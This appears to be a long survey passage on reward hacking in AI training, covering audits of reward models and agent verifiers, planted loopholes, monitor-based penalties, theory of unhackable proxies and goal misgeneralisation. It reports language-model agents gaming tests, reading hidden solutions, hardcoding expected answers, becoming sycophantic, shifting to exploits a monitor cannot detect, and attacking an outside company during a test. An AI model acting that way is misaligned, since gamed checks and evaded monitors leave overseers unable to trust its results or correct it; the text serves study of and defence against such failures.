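The calculation is certain, but Kalai and colleagues' claim about language models also depends on the assumption that developers choose models and training methods by their benchmark scores. They support the argument with theory and the survey of benchmarks, not by training models under different marking schemes. When a right-or-wrong grader supplies the training reward itself, the incentive to guess follows directly from the calculation.

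"Why Language Models Hallucinate" recommends stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions for each question. Answering only when confidence exceeds t is then the best policy at every threshold. A checker can test whether a model follows this policy by varying t and comparing how often the model answers and how often it is wrong.

All this assumes that the grader recognises wrong answers. Suppose the penalty for a wrong answer is 3, but the grader accepts one wrong answer in five. A wrong answer is then worth 0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2 on average, so answering has a positive expected reward when confidence is above 2.2/3.2, or about 69%, instead of 75%. If the grader accepts three wrong answers in four, guessing never lowers the expected reward. The designer therefore needs to search for wrong answers that the grader accepts.

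### Searching a learned reward model

Researchers began searching learned rewards for errors well before the current generation of language models. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, did so before training an agent on the reward. They first trained a model of how the environment works, then used it to invent trajectories that a person could label. Each trajectory τ maximised

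J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how informative the trajectory would be, p(τ) is its probability under the model of the environment, and λ sets the balance between the two. With λ at zero, the trajectories can be incomprehensible. With a very high λ, they are ordinary and reveal little.

One version of J was the predicted reward itself, so the person saw the behaviour that the reward model rated highest and could mark it down if the rating was wrong. Other versions selected behaviour with the lowest predicted reward, behaviour on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, or behaviour unlike anything already labelled. The person marked each step as good, neutral or unsafe. The reward model then trained on the new labels, and the process repeated.

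In a navigation task, the resulting reward model detected every unsafe state, and the agent trained on it never entered one. The comparison methods didn't learn to detect any unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. However, the labels came from simulated users, who never misread an invented scene, whereas a real person might.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, examined reward models using saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects the output. In one task, an agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block in one of two corners of a grid. They trained a neural network to predict this reward from images of the grid before and after each move. The saliency map suggested that the network mostly ignored the image from before the move. The network needed that image to locate the goal, because the agent covers the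 goal block on arrival.

They guessed that the network had instead learned to give 1 if no goal block is visible and 0 otherwise. To test this, they made images that would never occur in the task. The network gave a reward of about 1 when they removed the goal, although the agent had reached nothing. It gave about 0 when there were two goals and the agent reached one of them, and a negative reward when there were many goals.

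Agents trained on this faulty reward, which was higher when fewer goal blocks were visible, did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a new version of the grid with two goals. Moving onto either goal covered it, so the agent still earned more there than elsewhere. Michaud and colleagues point out that the fault would matter if the grid contained an object that removed the goals, because the agent would then head for that object. Inspecting a reward model can reveal the rule it has learned, but whether that rule creates a bad incentive depends on what the environment allows the agent to do.

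### Training an attacker against the reward model

Hand-made test images are practical for a small grid, but checking text rewards requires a way to generate test cases automatically. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, train two opposing models against a fixed reward model. The Hacker is a language model that learns to write high-scoring responses. The Auditor is a small network that takes the reward model's internal activations as input and estimates the probability A that a response deserves its score.

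If R is the score from the reward model, the Hacker's reward is

R + λ log A

with a further penalty that keeps its text close to ordinary language. Since log A is strongly negative when A is near 0, the Hacker earns most from exploits that the Auditor doesn't yet recognise. The Auditor then trains on these exploits, and the contest continues.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses are good, so labelling all of them as exploits would give the Auditor some wrong labels. The method compares each one with two other responses to the same prompt, one that people preferred and one that they rejected. It labels the Hacker's response as an exploit if it scores higher than the preferred response but, in the reward model's activations, differs from the rejected response in a different direction than the preferred response does.

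In the second stage, an ordinary language model trains on the reward R × A^γ, where γ controls how much doubt reduces the score. With γ = 1, an exploit with a score of 10 and an A of 0.1 receives a reward of 1, while an honest response with a score of 6 and an A of 0.9 receives 5.4. The formula works as intended only for positive scores, because a low A raises a negative score. For example, an A of 0.1 would raise a suspicious response's score from −4 to −0.4. A reward model trained on pairs of responses has no natural zero, so a designer has to set one before applying the formula.

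Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three problems: sycophancy, where a model abandons correct answers when the user disagrees; needlessly long responses; and code written to pass its tests without solving the task. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | Reward reduced by the Auditor |
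|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 34.1% | 67.6% | 43.1% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.4 | 78.6 |
| Response length in tokens | 142 | 341 | 184 | 157 |
| Code that games its tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 32.3% | 18.4% |
| Code that passes held-out tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.8% | 38.4% |

Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses helps even without the Auditor, so part of the benefit comes from the search itself. The Auditor adds to this benefit with little loss of helpfulness. But the trained model still games its tests almost five times as often as it did before reinforcement learning. The Auditor needs examples of good responses, which Beigi and colleagues verified with a separate measure of quality for each task. A designer without such a measure would have to trust the original preference data.

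In another test, a Hacker trained only to game coding tasks also became 22.5% more sycophantic, although its training did not reward sycophancy. A search on one kind of task may therefore reveal weaknesses that matter on others.

### Auditing the graders of agent tasks

Language models that act as agents, for instance by running commands on a computer, usually train on tasks where a program called a verifier checks the result and assigns the reward. In *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 such tasks from five collections. They instructed three frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, to pass each verifier without doing the task. The models couldn't see the verifiers' code.

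The models passed in 4,848 attempts. A language model judged that 3,632 of these (75%) were exploits and the rest were real solutions. The exploits covered 409 tasks, or 22% of the total. In Terminal Bench 2.0, a popular benchmark of command-line tasks, 47 of 89 tasks (53%) had at least one confirmed exploit. The researchers checked the first 49 exploitable tasks by hand and found no false alarms. If those tasks had been a random sample, the false alarm rate would be below about 6% with 95% confidence.

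Many verifiers tested for a sign of the right result instead of the result itself. For example, a verifier might check that a file existed or that a report contained the expected text, without checking how either was produced. Some tasks had several unrelated exploits, so fixing one did not fix the others.

The 22% is a minimum for these tasks, since other models or more attempts might find further exploits. It indicates where a bad incentive could exist, but doesn't measure how often a model would use an exploit without being told to look for one. If a verifier awards 1 for a pass and 0 otherwise, a strategy's expected reward is its probability of passing. An exploit therefore has a higher expected reward than honest work whenever it is more likely to pass, so a reliable exploit is most dangerous on a task that the model can rarely solve.

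Zeng and colleagues then repaired the verifiers automatically. They first moved each verifier to a separate sandbox and copied over only the files it needed, so that an agent couldn't alter the checking code. A language model with full access to the verifier's code then searched for exploits, and another proposed a repair for each one. The system accepted a repair only if a review found that it hadn't removed a real check, known honest solutions still passed, and a fresh model could still solve the task honestly. The search then started again on the repaired version.

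A relatively weak model, GPT-5.6 Luna, made the repairs, and stronger models attacked the results. The table shows the percentage of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 Terminal Bench tasks.

| Verifier | Honest attempts | Exploits without the verifier's code | Exploits with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1 | 69.9 | 99.3 |
| In a separate sandbox | 94.4 | 30.1 | 96.1 |
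| After repeated repairs | 91.2 | 12.1 | 63.1 |
| After repairs without the three tests | 71.2 | 7.5 | 57.5 |

A low exploit rate is not enough, because a verifier that rejects everything would have no exploits. In the last row, the repairs without the three tests stopped slightly more exploits but also rejected many honest solutions.

Before the repairs, Claude Opus 5 found exploits without help in 295 tasks across the three collections used in the repair experiments. After the repairs, it failed to find an exploit in any of three attempts on 201 of those tasks. Three failures don't prove that a task is safe, because an attacker who succeeds on one attempt in five would fail three times in a row about half the time. Zeng and colleagues also don't establish how the repaired verifiers would affect a model trained on them.

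### Planted loopholes

An audit finds natural loopholes, but somebody has to judge whether each suspicious pass was an exploit. Planting loopholes in the environment avoids the need for that judgement. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) defines a hack-verifiable environment as one that contains known loopholes and automatically records every use of them. A layer of software around the original task handles all the agent's actions. For each loophole, a function returns 1 if an action uses it and 0 if not, so no person or language model has to interpret the agent's behaviour.

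In May 2026, they applied this method to 21 text games. They gave the agent access to a small file system, where they hid the solution to a puzzle, a bug in the game's code, or the instructions given to an opponent. Across 12 models, agents used a loophole in 17% of runs on average, but the rate depended heavily on the type of loophole, so a low rate for one type is poor evidence about another. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited bugs in 28% of runs. GLM-5.1 read its opponent's instructions in 60% of runs and tried to change them in only 6%.

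Agents used loopholes more often when the puzzles were harder. This fits the comparison of passing probabilities, since a harder puzzle makes honest play less likely to succeed but leaves the loophole just as easy to use. The models weren't training on these games, though, so the comparison explains their behaviour only if they had learned a similar habit earlier. Forbidding exploits made them less frequent but didn't eliminate them. In repeated games of Wordle, a model that had used the loophole once almost always used it again.

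In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 tasks in a newer version of Terminal Bench. They ran five models with different instructions and recorded every access to the planted files.

| Instruction | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 47.7% |
| Avoid any vulnerability that may exist | 15.9% | 59.8% |
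| Do not read this folder | 0% | 16.3% |

The general warning is the most realistic of these, because a designer who knew about a natural loophole would normally close it. This warning more than halved the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini's rate rose, but that may be chance, since there were fewer than 90 tasks per condition. The other three models also used the folder less as the instructions became more specific.

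The accesses were recorded exactly, but how to interpret them is less clear. The article describes a note in the folder as a warning to stay out, but the note it reproduces only explains what the folder contains. Without a warning in the instructions, an agent that read the files broke no stated rule. In one case, Claude Opus 5 reported that it had read the tests and offered to redo the task without them.

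Planted loopholes work well for comparing models or instructions, because every run contains the same loophole and counting exploits doesn't depend on a judge. They can also test a detector, since the designer knows which runs it should flag. They don't show how many natural loopholes a task has or how hard those are to find. Roth and colleagues describe their terminal results as a lower bound, because an agent that cheats in any other way counts as honest.

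Different tests also rank models differently. Among four of the models, GLM-5.2 used the planted folder most often but cheated least on a benchmark where passing the tests requires violating the specification. The four models cheated on 78% to 100% of tasks in that benchmark, but on at most 2% in another coding benchmark.

### Why acceptance can rise while correctness falls

A grader with a few loopholes may judge most responses correctly at first but make more mistakes during training, as the model changes which responses it produces. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this problem for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check awards 1 to each response it accepts and 0 to the rest. The analysis assumes that the check accepts every correct response and some wrong ones.

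Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a question. One is correct, one is wrong but accepted, and one is wrong and rejected. The model starts by giving them 10%, 60% and 30% of the time, so its average reward is 0.7. Each answer has an internal score, and the model chooses answers with probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these scores. A basic training step changes each score by

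probability of the answer × (its reward − average reward)

The correct answer's score rises by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, the accepted error's score rises by 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, and the rejected answer's score falls by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The accepted error's score rises six times as much as the correct answer's because the model produces the error six times as often.

| Training steps | Correct | Accepted error | Rejected | Total accepted |
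|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 70.0% |
| 1 | 9.7% | 67.5% | 22.8% | 77.2% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 88.5% | 5.4% | 94.6% |

If the model had started by giving the correct answer 60% of the time and the accepted error 10% of the time, the two columns would swap, and correctness would rise to 88.5%. The acceptance rate in the last column would stay the same, so a designer who saw only that rate couldn't tell a successful training run from a failed one.

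Moya and colleagues prove that no method can reliably distinguish runs where the check accepted wrong responses from runs where it didn't, using a training record that contains only the model's responses, the check's verdicts and quantities calculated from them. No correction based only on that record can guarantee fewer errors without risking fewer correct responses. Someone who knows the right answers can tell the runs apart by reading the responses, but they are using information that the check doesn't have.

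They also derive when correctness falls. If p is the acceptance rate and q is the share of accepted responses that are wrong, correctness is p(1 − q), which falls when q grows fast enough to outweigh the growth in p. In the three-answer example, q grows only if it starts above one half. In a neural network, all responses depend on the same parameters, so an update that favours correct answers over rejected ones may favour accepted errors even more. The share q can then grow even if it starts below one half. In one simple experiment where q started at 30%, correctness first improved and later declined.

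In the clearest result, Moya and colleagues trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The automatic grader checked only the last two digits, and each prompt included a wrong answer that would pass. After 20 rounds of training, the grader accepted 99.4% of responses to new prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the task to make this error easy, so the figures show that this failure can happen, not that it is typical.

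They then used a reliable check on accepted responses and adjusted the training to reduce the probability of the errors it found. The adjustment leaves the growth in acceptance unchanged, so the probability taken from these errors goes to correct responses. Correctness reached 97.2% when they checked every accepted response and 95.2% when they checked a quarter of them.

### Where to spend a limited number of careful checks

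Careful checks, such as a full set of tests or an expert's reading, are often too slow or expensive to run on every response, so the obvious approach is to check a random sample. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues found in October 2026 that whether exploits disappear can depend on which responses are checked.

Their analysis concerns GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common training method that samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards. A response's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. Some versions also divide the advantage by the spread of rewards within the group.

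In a group of 16 responses where a pass earns 3.5 and a failure 0.5, an exploit that is the only response to pass has an advantage of 2.81. If 12 responses pass, each has an advantage of only 0.75, and if all 16 pass, the group has no effect on training. Dividing by the spread of the rewards makes the contrast even greater. An exploit therefore has the most influence where few other responses pass, so catching it there does the most good. Li and colleagues' method ranks groups by the number of passes and checks whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has used up its budget.

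The reward given to a caught exploit also affects what the model learns. If four of the 16 responses are exploits and 12 are failures, the exploits have an advantage of 2.25 while they go uncaught, and the failures have an advantage of −0.75. If the designer gives caught exploits the same reward as failures, all 16 responses have an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If caught exploits instead earn −2.5, as far below a failure as a pass is above it, their advantage becomes −2.25, and training discourages exploits as strongly as it previously encouraged them.

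Li and colleagues tested this on programming problems with a model that already produced exploits about a quarter of the time. They budgeted enough checks for a third of passing responses. In all three runs, checking the groups with the fewest passes reduced exploits to almost zero within about ten steps. With the same penalty and budget rule, exploit rates late in training were 36% to 52% when the researchers checked random groups and 46% to 56% when they checked random individual responses. Checking the groups with the fewest passes also took about half as many checks, because the budget is a share of passing responses and there are fewer of these once exploits disappear.

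The penalty was essential, because when caught exploits earned the same as ordinary failures, checking the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than checking random ones. In a second environment, based on arithmetic puzzles, the method used 28% as many checks as a baseline that checked every pass, and its accuracy on new problems stayed within about two points of the baseline's.

Which responses to check first depends on the purpose of the checks. Li and colleagues note that earlier work, which aims to estimate the result of a full set of checks, targets groups with more passes because this makes the estimate less noisy. A designer who wants to know the overall exploit rate should therefore check different responses from one who wants to reduce it.

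### Penalising only detected exploits

Li and colleagues assume that the careful check catches every exploit it examines. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a monitor that consistently misses certain exploits has a different effect. In one of the paper's toy tasks, a model answers simple questions. It earns 1 for a correct answer, and a faulty reward adds 0.1 for certain filler words. The monitor recognises "actually" but not "indeed". The last column assumes a penalty of 0.5.

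| Answer | Original reward | Detected | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A banana is yellow | 1.0 | No | 1.0 |
| A banana is actually yellow | 1.1 | Yes | 0.6 |
| A banana is indeed yellow | 1.1 | No | 1.1 |

Before the penalty, the two faulty answers tie for the highest reward. The penalty removes the incentive to give the detected one, but the undetected one then has the highest reward alone, and a larger penalty wouldn't change that.

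Ward and colleagues found the same effect with an 8-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles that allowed three kinds of exploit, only one of which the monitor could detect. Without a penalty, the model used the detectable exploit in most responses. With the penalty, it stopped using that exploit entirely but used an undetected one in about 26% of responses, up from 1.6% before this training. The size of the penalty made little difference.

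A designer who measured success with the same monitor would have recorded an exploit rate of zero. The rate is informative only if it comes from a check that played no part in the reward. The reduced reward in Beigi and colleagues' method carries the same risk, because the Auditor stays fixed while the final model trains. Training the Auditor against an opponent that tries to evade it should help it catch more exploits, but the remaining cases of gamed tests may include some it never learned to recognise.

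Ward and colleagues propose using the monitor without changing the reward, so the model gets no extra reward for evading the monitor. They add two sets of new parameters to the model and delete the first set after training. Responses that the monitor flags update only the first set, while all other responses update both. In the arithmetic task, deleting the first set reduced exploits of every kind to nearly zero, and the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

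The monitor contributed to this result, because when every response updated both sets, the model still used exploits in about 22% of its responses after the deletion. The method also relied on extra training on a set of programming problems, a similar environment without loopholes. Training on those problems alone produced no exploits but improved performance on the puzzles only slightly. Using the method as tested therefore requires a related task with a trustworthy reward, which may be hard to find for the kinds of work where graders are weakest.

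## Where the analysis fails for complex models

The checks described so far depend on conditions that hold for a small grid but often fail for a large neural network. They compare a limited set of behaviours, accept a learned reward if its average error is small, and test a reward function against agents of one ability level. They also rely on the designer knowing every available action and on training producing the behaviour with the highest return.

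### Comparing every policy

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a designer could rule out misranked pairs among all policies, not just among a few listed behaviours. They call two reward functions hackable if there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

and unhackable otherwise. Here J₁ can stand for the expected return under the true reward function, and J₂ for the expected return under the designer's imperfect version of it, the proxy. An unhackable proxy may score two policies equally when one is better, but it never puts them in the wrong order.

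The main theorem covers all stochastic policies, which can choose between actions at random. Two reward functions that rank these policies differently are hackable unless one of them gives every policy the same return. Any informative proxy that isn't equivalent to the true reward function therefore misranks some pair of policies.

The proof relies on the fact that expected return is a weighted sum. Let F(s, a) be a policy's visit frequency, the expected number of times that it takes action a in state s, with later visits discounted. Then

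J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a)

so J is linear in the visit frequencies. Take a single choice between two actions, and let x be the probability of choosing the first. Each reward function's expected return is then a straight line in x. Two lines that slope the same way rank all policies identically, and two lines that slope in opposite directions are hackable. The only other possibility is a flat line, which gives every policy the same return.

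With two such choices, reward functions can differ in subtler ways. Suppose a robot cleans the kitchen with probability x and the bedroom with probability y. The designer values a clean kitchen at 2 and a clean bedroom at 1, so the true return is 2x + y. The proxy gives 1 for each, so the proxy return is x + y.

| Policy | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Always clean only the kitchen | 2 | 1 |
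| Clean the kitchen 60% of the time, never the bedroom | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Always clean only the bedroom | 1 | 1 |

The proxy scores the two "always" policies equally, which is not a reversal. But it ranks the policy of always cleaning the bedroom above the policy of cleaning the kitchen 60% of the time, and the true reward function ranks them the other way round.

Raising x by 0.02 and lowering y by 0.03 adds 0.01 to the true return and subtracts 0.01 from the proxy return. Because both returns are linear, this works from any policy with room for the change. Any set of policies with some room to move in all directions therefore contains a misranked pair. This includes the set of nearly optimal policies and the set of nearly deterministic ones. For example, the policy with x = 1 and y = 0.9 has a true return of 2.9 and a proxy return of 1.9, while the one with x = 0.94 and y = 1 has a true return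 of 2.88 and a proxy return of 1.94. Both come within 0.1 of the highest proxy return, but the proxy misranks them. Choosing the policy with the higher proxy return loses only 0.02 in true return.

The result is more positive for finite sets of policies. If the robot must either always or never clean each room, it has only four policies, and the proxy doesn't reverse the ranking of any two. Skalse and colleagues proved that every reward function has an informative, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it, for any finite set of policies whose visit frequencies don't all lie on one straight line. Their proof used the straight-line condition without stating it, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) added it to the theorem. The example needs two rooms because a single choice between two actions fails this condition.

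Skalse and colleagues also use a cleaning robot to show which simplifications of the reward are safe for deterministic policies. If three rooms are equally valuable, the designer can leave one out of the reward. Leaving out two is unsafe, because the proxy then gives a higher reward for cleaning the remaining room than for cleaning both of the others. Roughly, an omission is safe if the omitted items are together worth no more than the least valuable item kept.

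A person may also rank policies in an order that no reward function can express. An example with two states and two actions in each has four deterministic policies, which can be strictly ordered in 24 ways. Reward functions that depend only on the current state and action can express just 12 of those orders.

The results for finite sets offer little reassurance for language models, which choose their words at random and change their probabilities gradually during training. But the theorem shows only that some pair of policies is misranked. Training may never reach that pair, or the loss of true reward may be trivial, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward function is far from certain to be hacked. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls their definition too restrictive. It argues that a better definition would first specify what counts as a reasonable proxy, then set a level of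 true reward below which optimising the proxy counts as hacking.

The theorem implies that almost every practical proxy misranks some policies, so a designer gains little from checking whether a particular proxy does. It is more useful to estimate how much true reward the worst misranking would lose and whether training is likely to reach it. Reward distances such as STARC put an upper bound on the loss, but only if the designer has a trusted reward function to compare the proxy against.

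### Small average errors

Developers often judge a learned reward model by its average error on a test set, but training changes which responses the policy produces.

Suppose a language model produces garbled text once in 100,000 responses and ordinary text otherwise. Ordinary responses have a true reward of 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. Garbled responses have a true reward of −1, but the reward model scores them 9. The average error is 10/100,000, or 0.0001, and a test set of 10,000 responses has about a 90% chance of containing no garbled text. Yet the policy with the highest predicted reward produces garbled text every time, so its predicted reward is 9 and its true reward is −1. If the language model produced garbled text a tenth as often, the average error would be ten times smaller, but this policy would be just as bad.

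Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. A standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, multiplied by a coefficient β that sets the penalty's strength. Under the best policy, the probability of each response is then its starting probability times e^(predicted reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

| Penalty strength β | Share of garbled responses | Predicted reward | True reward |
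|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.001% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.9% | 1.23 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 48% | 4.83 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 | 98.9% | 8.91 | −0.98 |

Lowering the penalty from 1 to 0.5 turns garbled text from an occasional fault into the model's normal behaviour. Garbled and ordinary responses become equally common at a penalty of β = 8/ln(100,000), or about 0.69, where 8 is the difference between their predicted rewards and 100,000 reflects how rare garbled text was at the start. The average error combines the size of an error with its frequency, so a designer who knows only the average cannot calculate this threshold.

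The Mirage reward function in the maze task failed for the same reason, since its error lay in a spot that randomly moving agents seldom reached. Accuracy is still useful evidence. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that a reward model's accuracy is related to the resulting policy's performance, but that the relationship can weaken when the accuracy test and the policy test use different prompts. A designer can reduce this problem by repeatedly sampling new test responses from the policy during training and checking the highest-scoring ones first.

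### Agents that become more capable

A more capable agent is more likely to find a rare error. In 2022, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* tested this with agents that controlled traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, or played the Atari game *Riverraid*. For each of nine faulty reward functions, the researchers varied the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of 100 to 10,000 depending on the environment. In some tasks they also varied the agent's training time, the precision of its actions and the quality of its observations.

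More capable agents often earned more reward under the faulty reward function and less under the true one. The true reward fell for five of the nine faulty functions. In four of these cases, it fell suddenly as the network grew, because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. The researchers call these changes phase transitions.

In one traffic task, an automated car had to merge onto a highway. The designers wanted short journey times but rewarded average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger networks learned to stop the car before it joined the highway. Suppose 20 cars travel at 20 metres per second if the automated car merges. If it stops and the other 19 travel at 22, the average speed rises to 20.9, even though the stopped car never completes its journey.

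This fault was present in the reward function at every network size. Greater ability only made the agent more likely to find it, and a designer could have found it before training by comparing merging with standing still. The pandemic task would have been harder to check by hand, because few designers would think to list early restrictions as suspicious. The larger network imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. The designers considered this politically damaging, but the reward function did not penalise political damage.

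More capable agents didn't always cause harm. When the *Riverraid* reward favoured surviving without shooting, larger networks generally also scored more points in the game, which was the true objective. But a correlation between the faulty and true rewards was not a reliable safeguard. In most of the tasks, the two were strongly and positively correlated across sampled episodes, and agents still exploited the difference.

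The researchers also tried to detect bad policies without using the true reward. Their detectors compared a policy's actions with those of a smaller, trusted policy and flagged large differences. Performance was the probability that a detector gave a random problematic policy a higher score than a random acceptable one, so guessing would achieve 50%. Across five tasks, the three reported detectors achieved between 45% and 89%, and each fell below 60% on at least one task. These figures are rough because each task had only 10 to 23 policies. The detectors can also flag a policy that differs from the trusted one because it is better.

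Those agents were tiny by current standards, and recent studies of language models have more mixed results. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 projects, ranging from a small file parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests combined those features. *SpecBench* measured reward hacking as the gap between the two pass rates. All models passed nearly all the visible tests. Stronger models tended to have smaller gaps, but even the strongest had one.

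*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found less hacking in larger models. Its largest model, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9% with the better reward design and clean training data. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) tested models on *EvilGenie*, a coding benchmark that they updated in May 2026. They found no significant trend in the hacking rate over time across all models, though the rate fell across successive Anthropic reasoning models.

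The *SpecBench* gap also includes failures that involve no exploitation. A weak model may have a large gap because it builds every feature properly but can't make them work together. Some of the apparent decline in hacking may therefore reflect better programming.

Harder tasks tend to bring more exploitation. In *SpecBench*, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference program, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions.

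Gabor and colleagues found a similar contrast by accident. Nine of their 154 problems had faulty tests or tests that rejected some valid solutions, so a correct program could fail. Three commercial coding agents wrote the expected answers into their code on two, three and four of these nine problems, respectively. On the other 145 problems, none did so more than 2.1% of the time.

More reasoning can also increase exploitation. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) tested models on inferring rules about trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A checker that tested only whether the rule gave the right labels would also accept a list of the eastbound trains. To detect this shortcut, the researchers renamed the trains and cars, so that a real rule still worked but a list of names did not. They found 40 shortcuts in the ten easiest levels and 458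 in the ten hardest. GPT-5-mini took 0 shortcuts at low reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high.

These results are compatible if models tend to use whichever approach is more likely to pass. A more capable model solves more tasks honestly, so it is less likely to exploit them, but it is also better at finding exploits for the tasks it still cannot solve. The hacking rate on a fixed benchmark may therefore fall while hacking shifts to harder tasks, a possibility that Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out.

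Differences in training make comparisons between models harder still. In Thaman's benchmark, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, compared with 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, draws no general conclusion about the effect of scale from such comparisons. A designer should therefore repeat the checks for each new model and include tasks that the model can barely solve.

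### Actions missing from the analysis

A comparison of returns covers only the actions in the designer's description of the environment. Suppose the delivery robot gets its +10 when a database records the parcel as delivered. If the robot can edit the database, it can collect the reward without moving, for a return of 10 instead of 8. A designer who assumed the robot could only move or stand still would leave the return of 10 out of the comparison.

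Adding an action to the analysis can raise the highest available return but never lower it, and the new best behaviour may be one the designer doesn't want. For a language model with access to a computer, almost any program it can write is a possible action, so nobody can list them all. Audits of graders can only sample these actions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test attacked Hugging Face, a company outside the test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the automated scorer worked.

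Even with a complete list of actions, a simulator may predict their consequences wrongly. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves a counterpart of the unhackability theorem for this case. If a simulator and the real environment don't rank policies identically, and neither gives every policy the same return, then the simulator ranks some pair of stochastic policies in the opposite order to the real environment. Unlike with reward functions, restricting the analysis to a finite set of policies doesn't guarantee that a safe but imperfect simulator exists.

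The paper also shows how accurate a simulator must be to rule out large reversals. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the simulator assigns to the wrong next states after any action, and let rewards lie between 0 and 1. A reversal is larger than ε if the simulator favours one policy by more than ε while reality favours the other by more than ε. No such reversal exists if

1/(1 − γ) ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

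The left-hand side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of future steps that matter to the agent. At γ = 0.9, the highest possible return is 10. To rule out reversals larger than a tenth of that, the simulator can misplace at most about 1.2% of the probability for any action. At γ = 0.99, the highest return is 100, and the same criterion lowers the limit to about 0.11%. Because δ describes the worst action in the worst state, the guarantee can fail if the simulator gets one obscure action badly wrong, even if it is accurate on average.

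### Whether trained agents pursue reward

An incentive shows which behaviour earns more reward, but not what a trained agent is trying to achieve. In *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that people often confuse the two. During training, reward strengthens whatever computations led the agent to act as it did. The resulting policy maps observations to actions and doesn't need to represent reward. A robot rewarded for putting away rubbish might come to pursue that, or something that usually accompanied it in training, without pursuing reward itself.

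Turner's argument also applies to behaviour that an agent never tries. In the training step from the three-answer example, an answer's score changes in proportion to its probability. If a model gives an answer once in a billion attempts, even a reward of 100 raises that answer's score by only about 0.0000001 per step. Value iteration, by contrast, would choose the answer immediately. On Turner's view, an agent that has never tampered with its reward has received no reinforcement for tampering, and it may avoid doing so if tampering would interfere with what it currently pursues.

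Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. In Jueng's grid, the goal is always in the bottom right corner. "Go to the goal" and "go to the bottom right corner" both earn an undiscounted return of 9.3, so training does not favour either. If the designer later moves the goal, an agent that learned to go to the corner will miss it, even though the reward function was sound.

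An agent can learn unintended behaviour even when checking the training reward alone would reveal no fault. Langosco, Koch and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* suggests viewing such failures as errors in a model of the environment, because the training levels misrepresent the situations the agent will face later.

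Observing an agent may not reveal its goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that two different reward functions can have the same optimal policy, so an observer cannot tell from the policy which one produced it. A designer can learn more by creating situations where the possible goals require different actions, such as a level with the coin in an unusual place.

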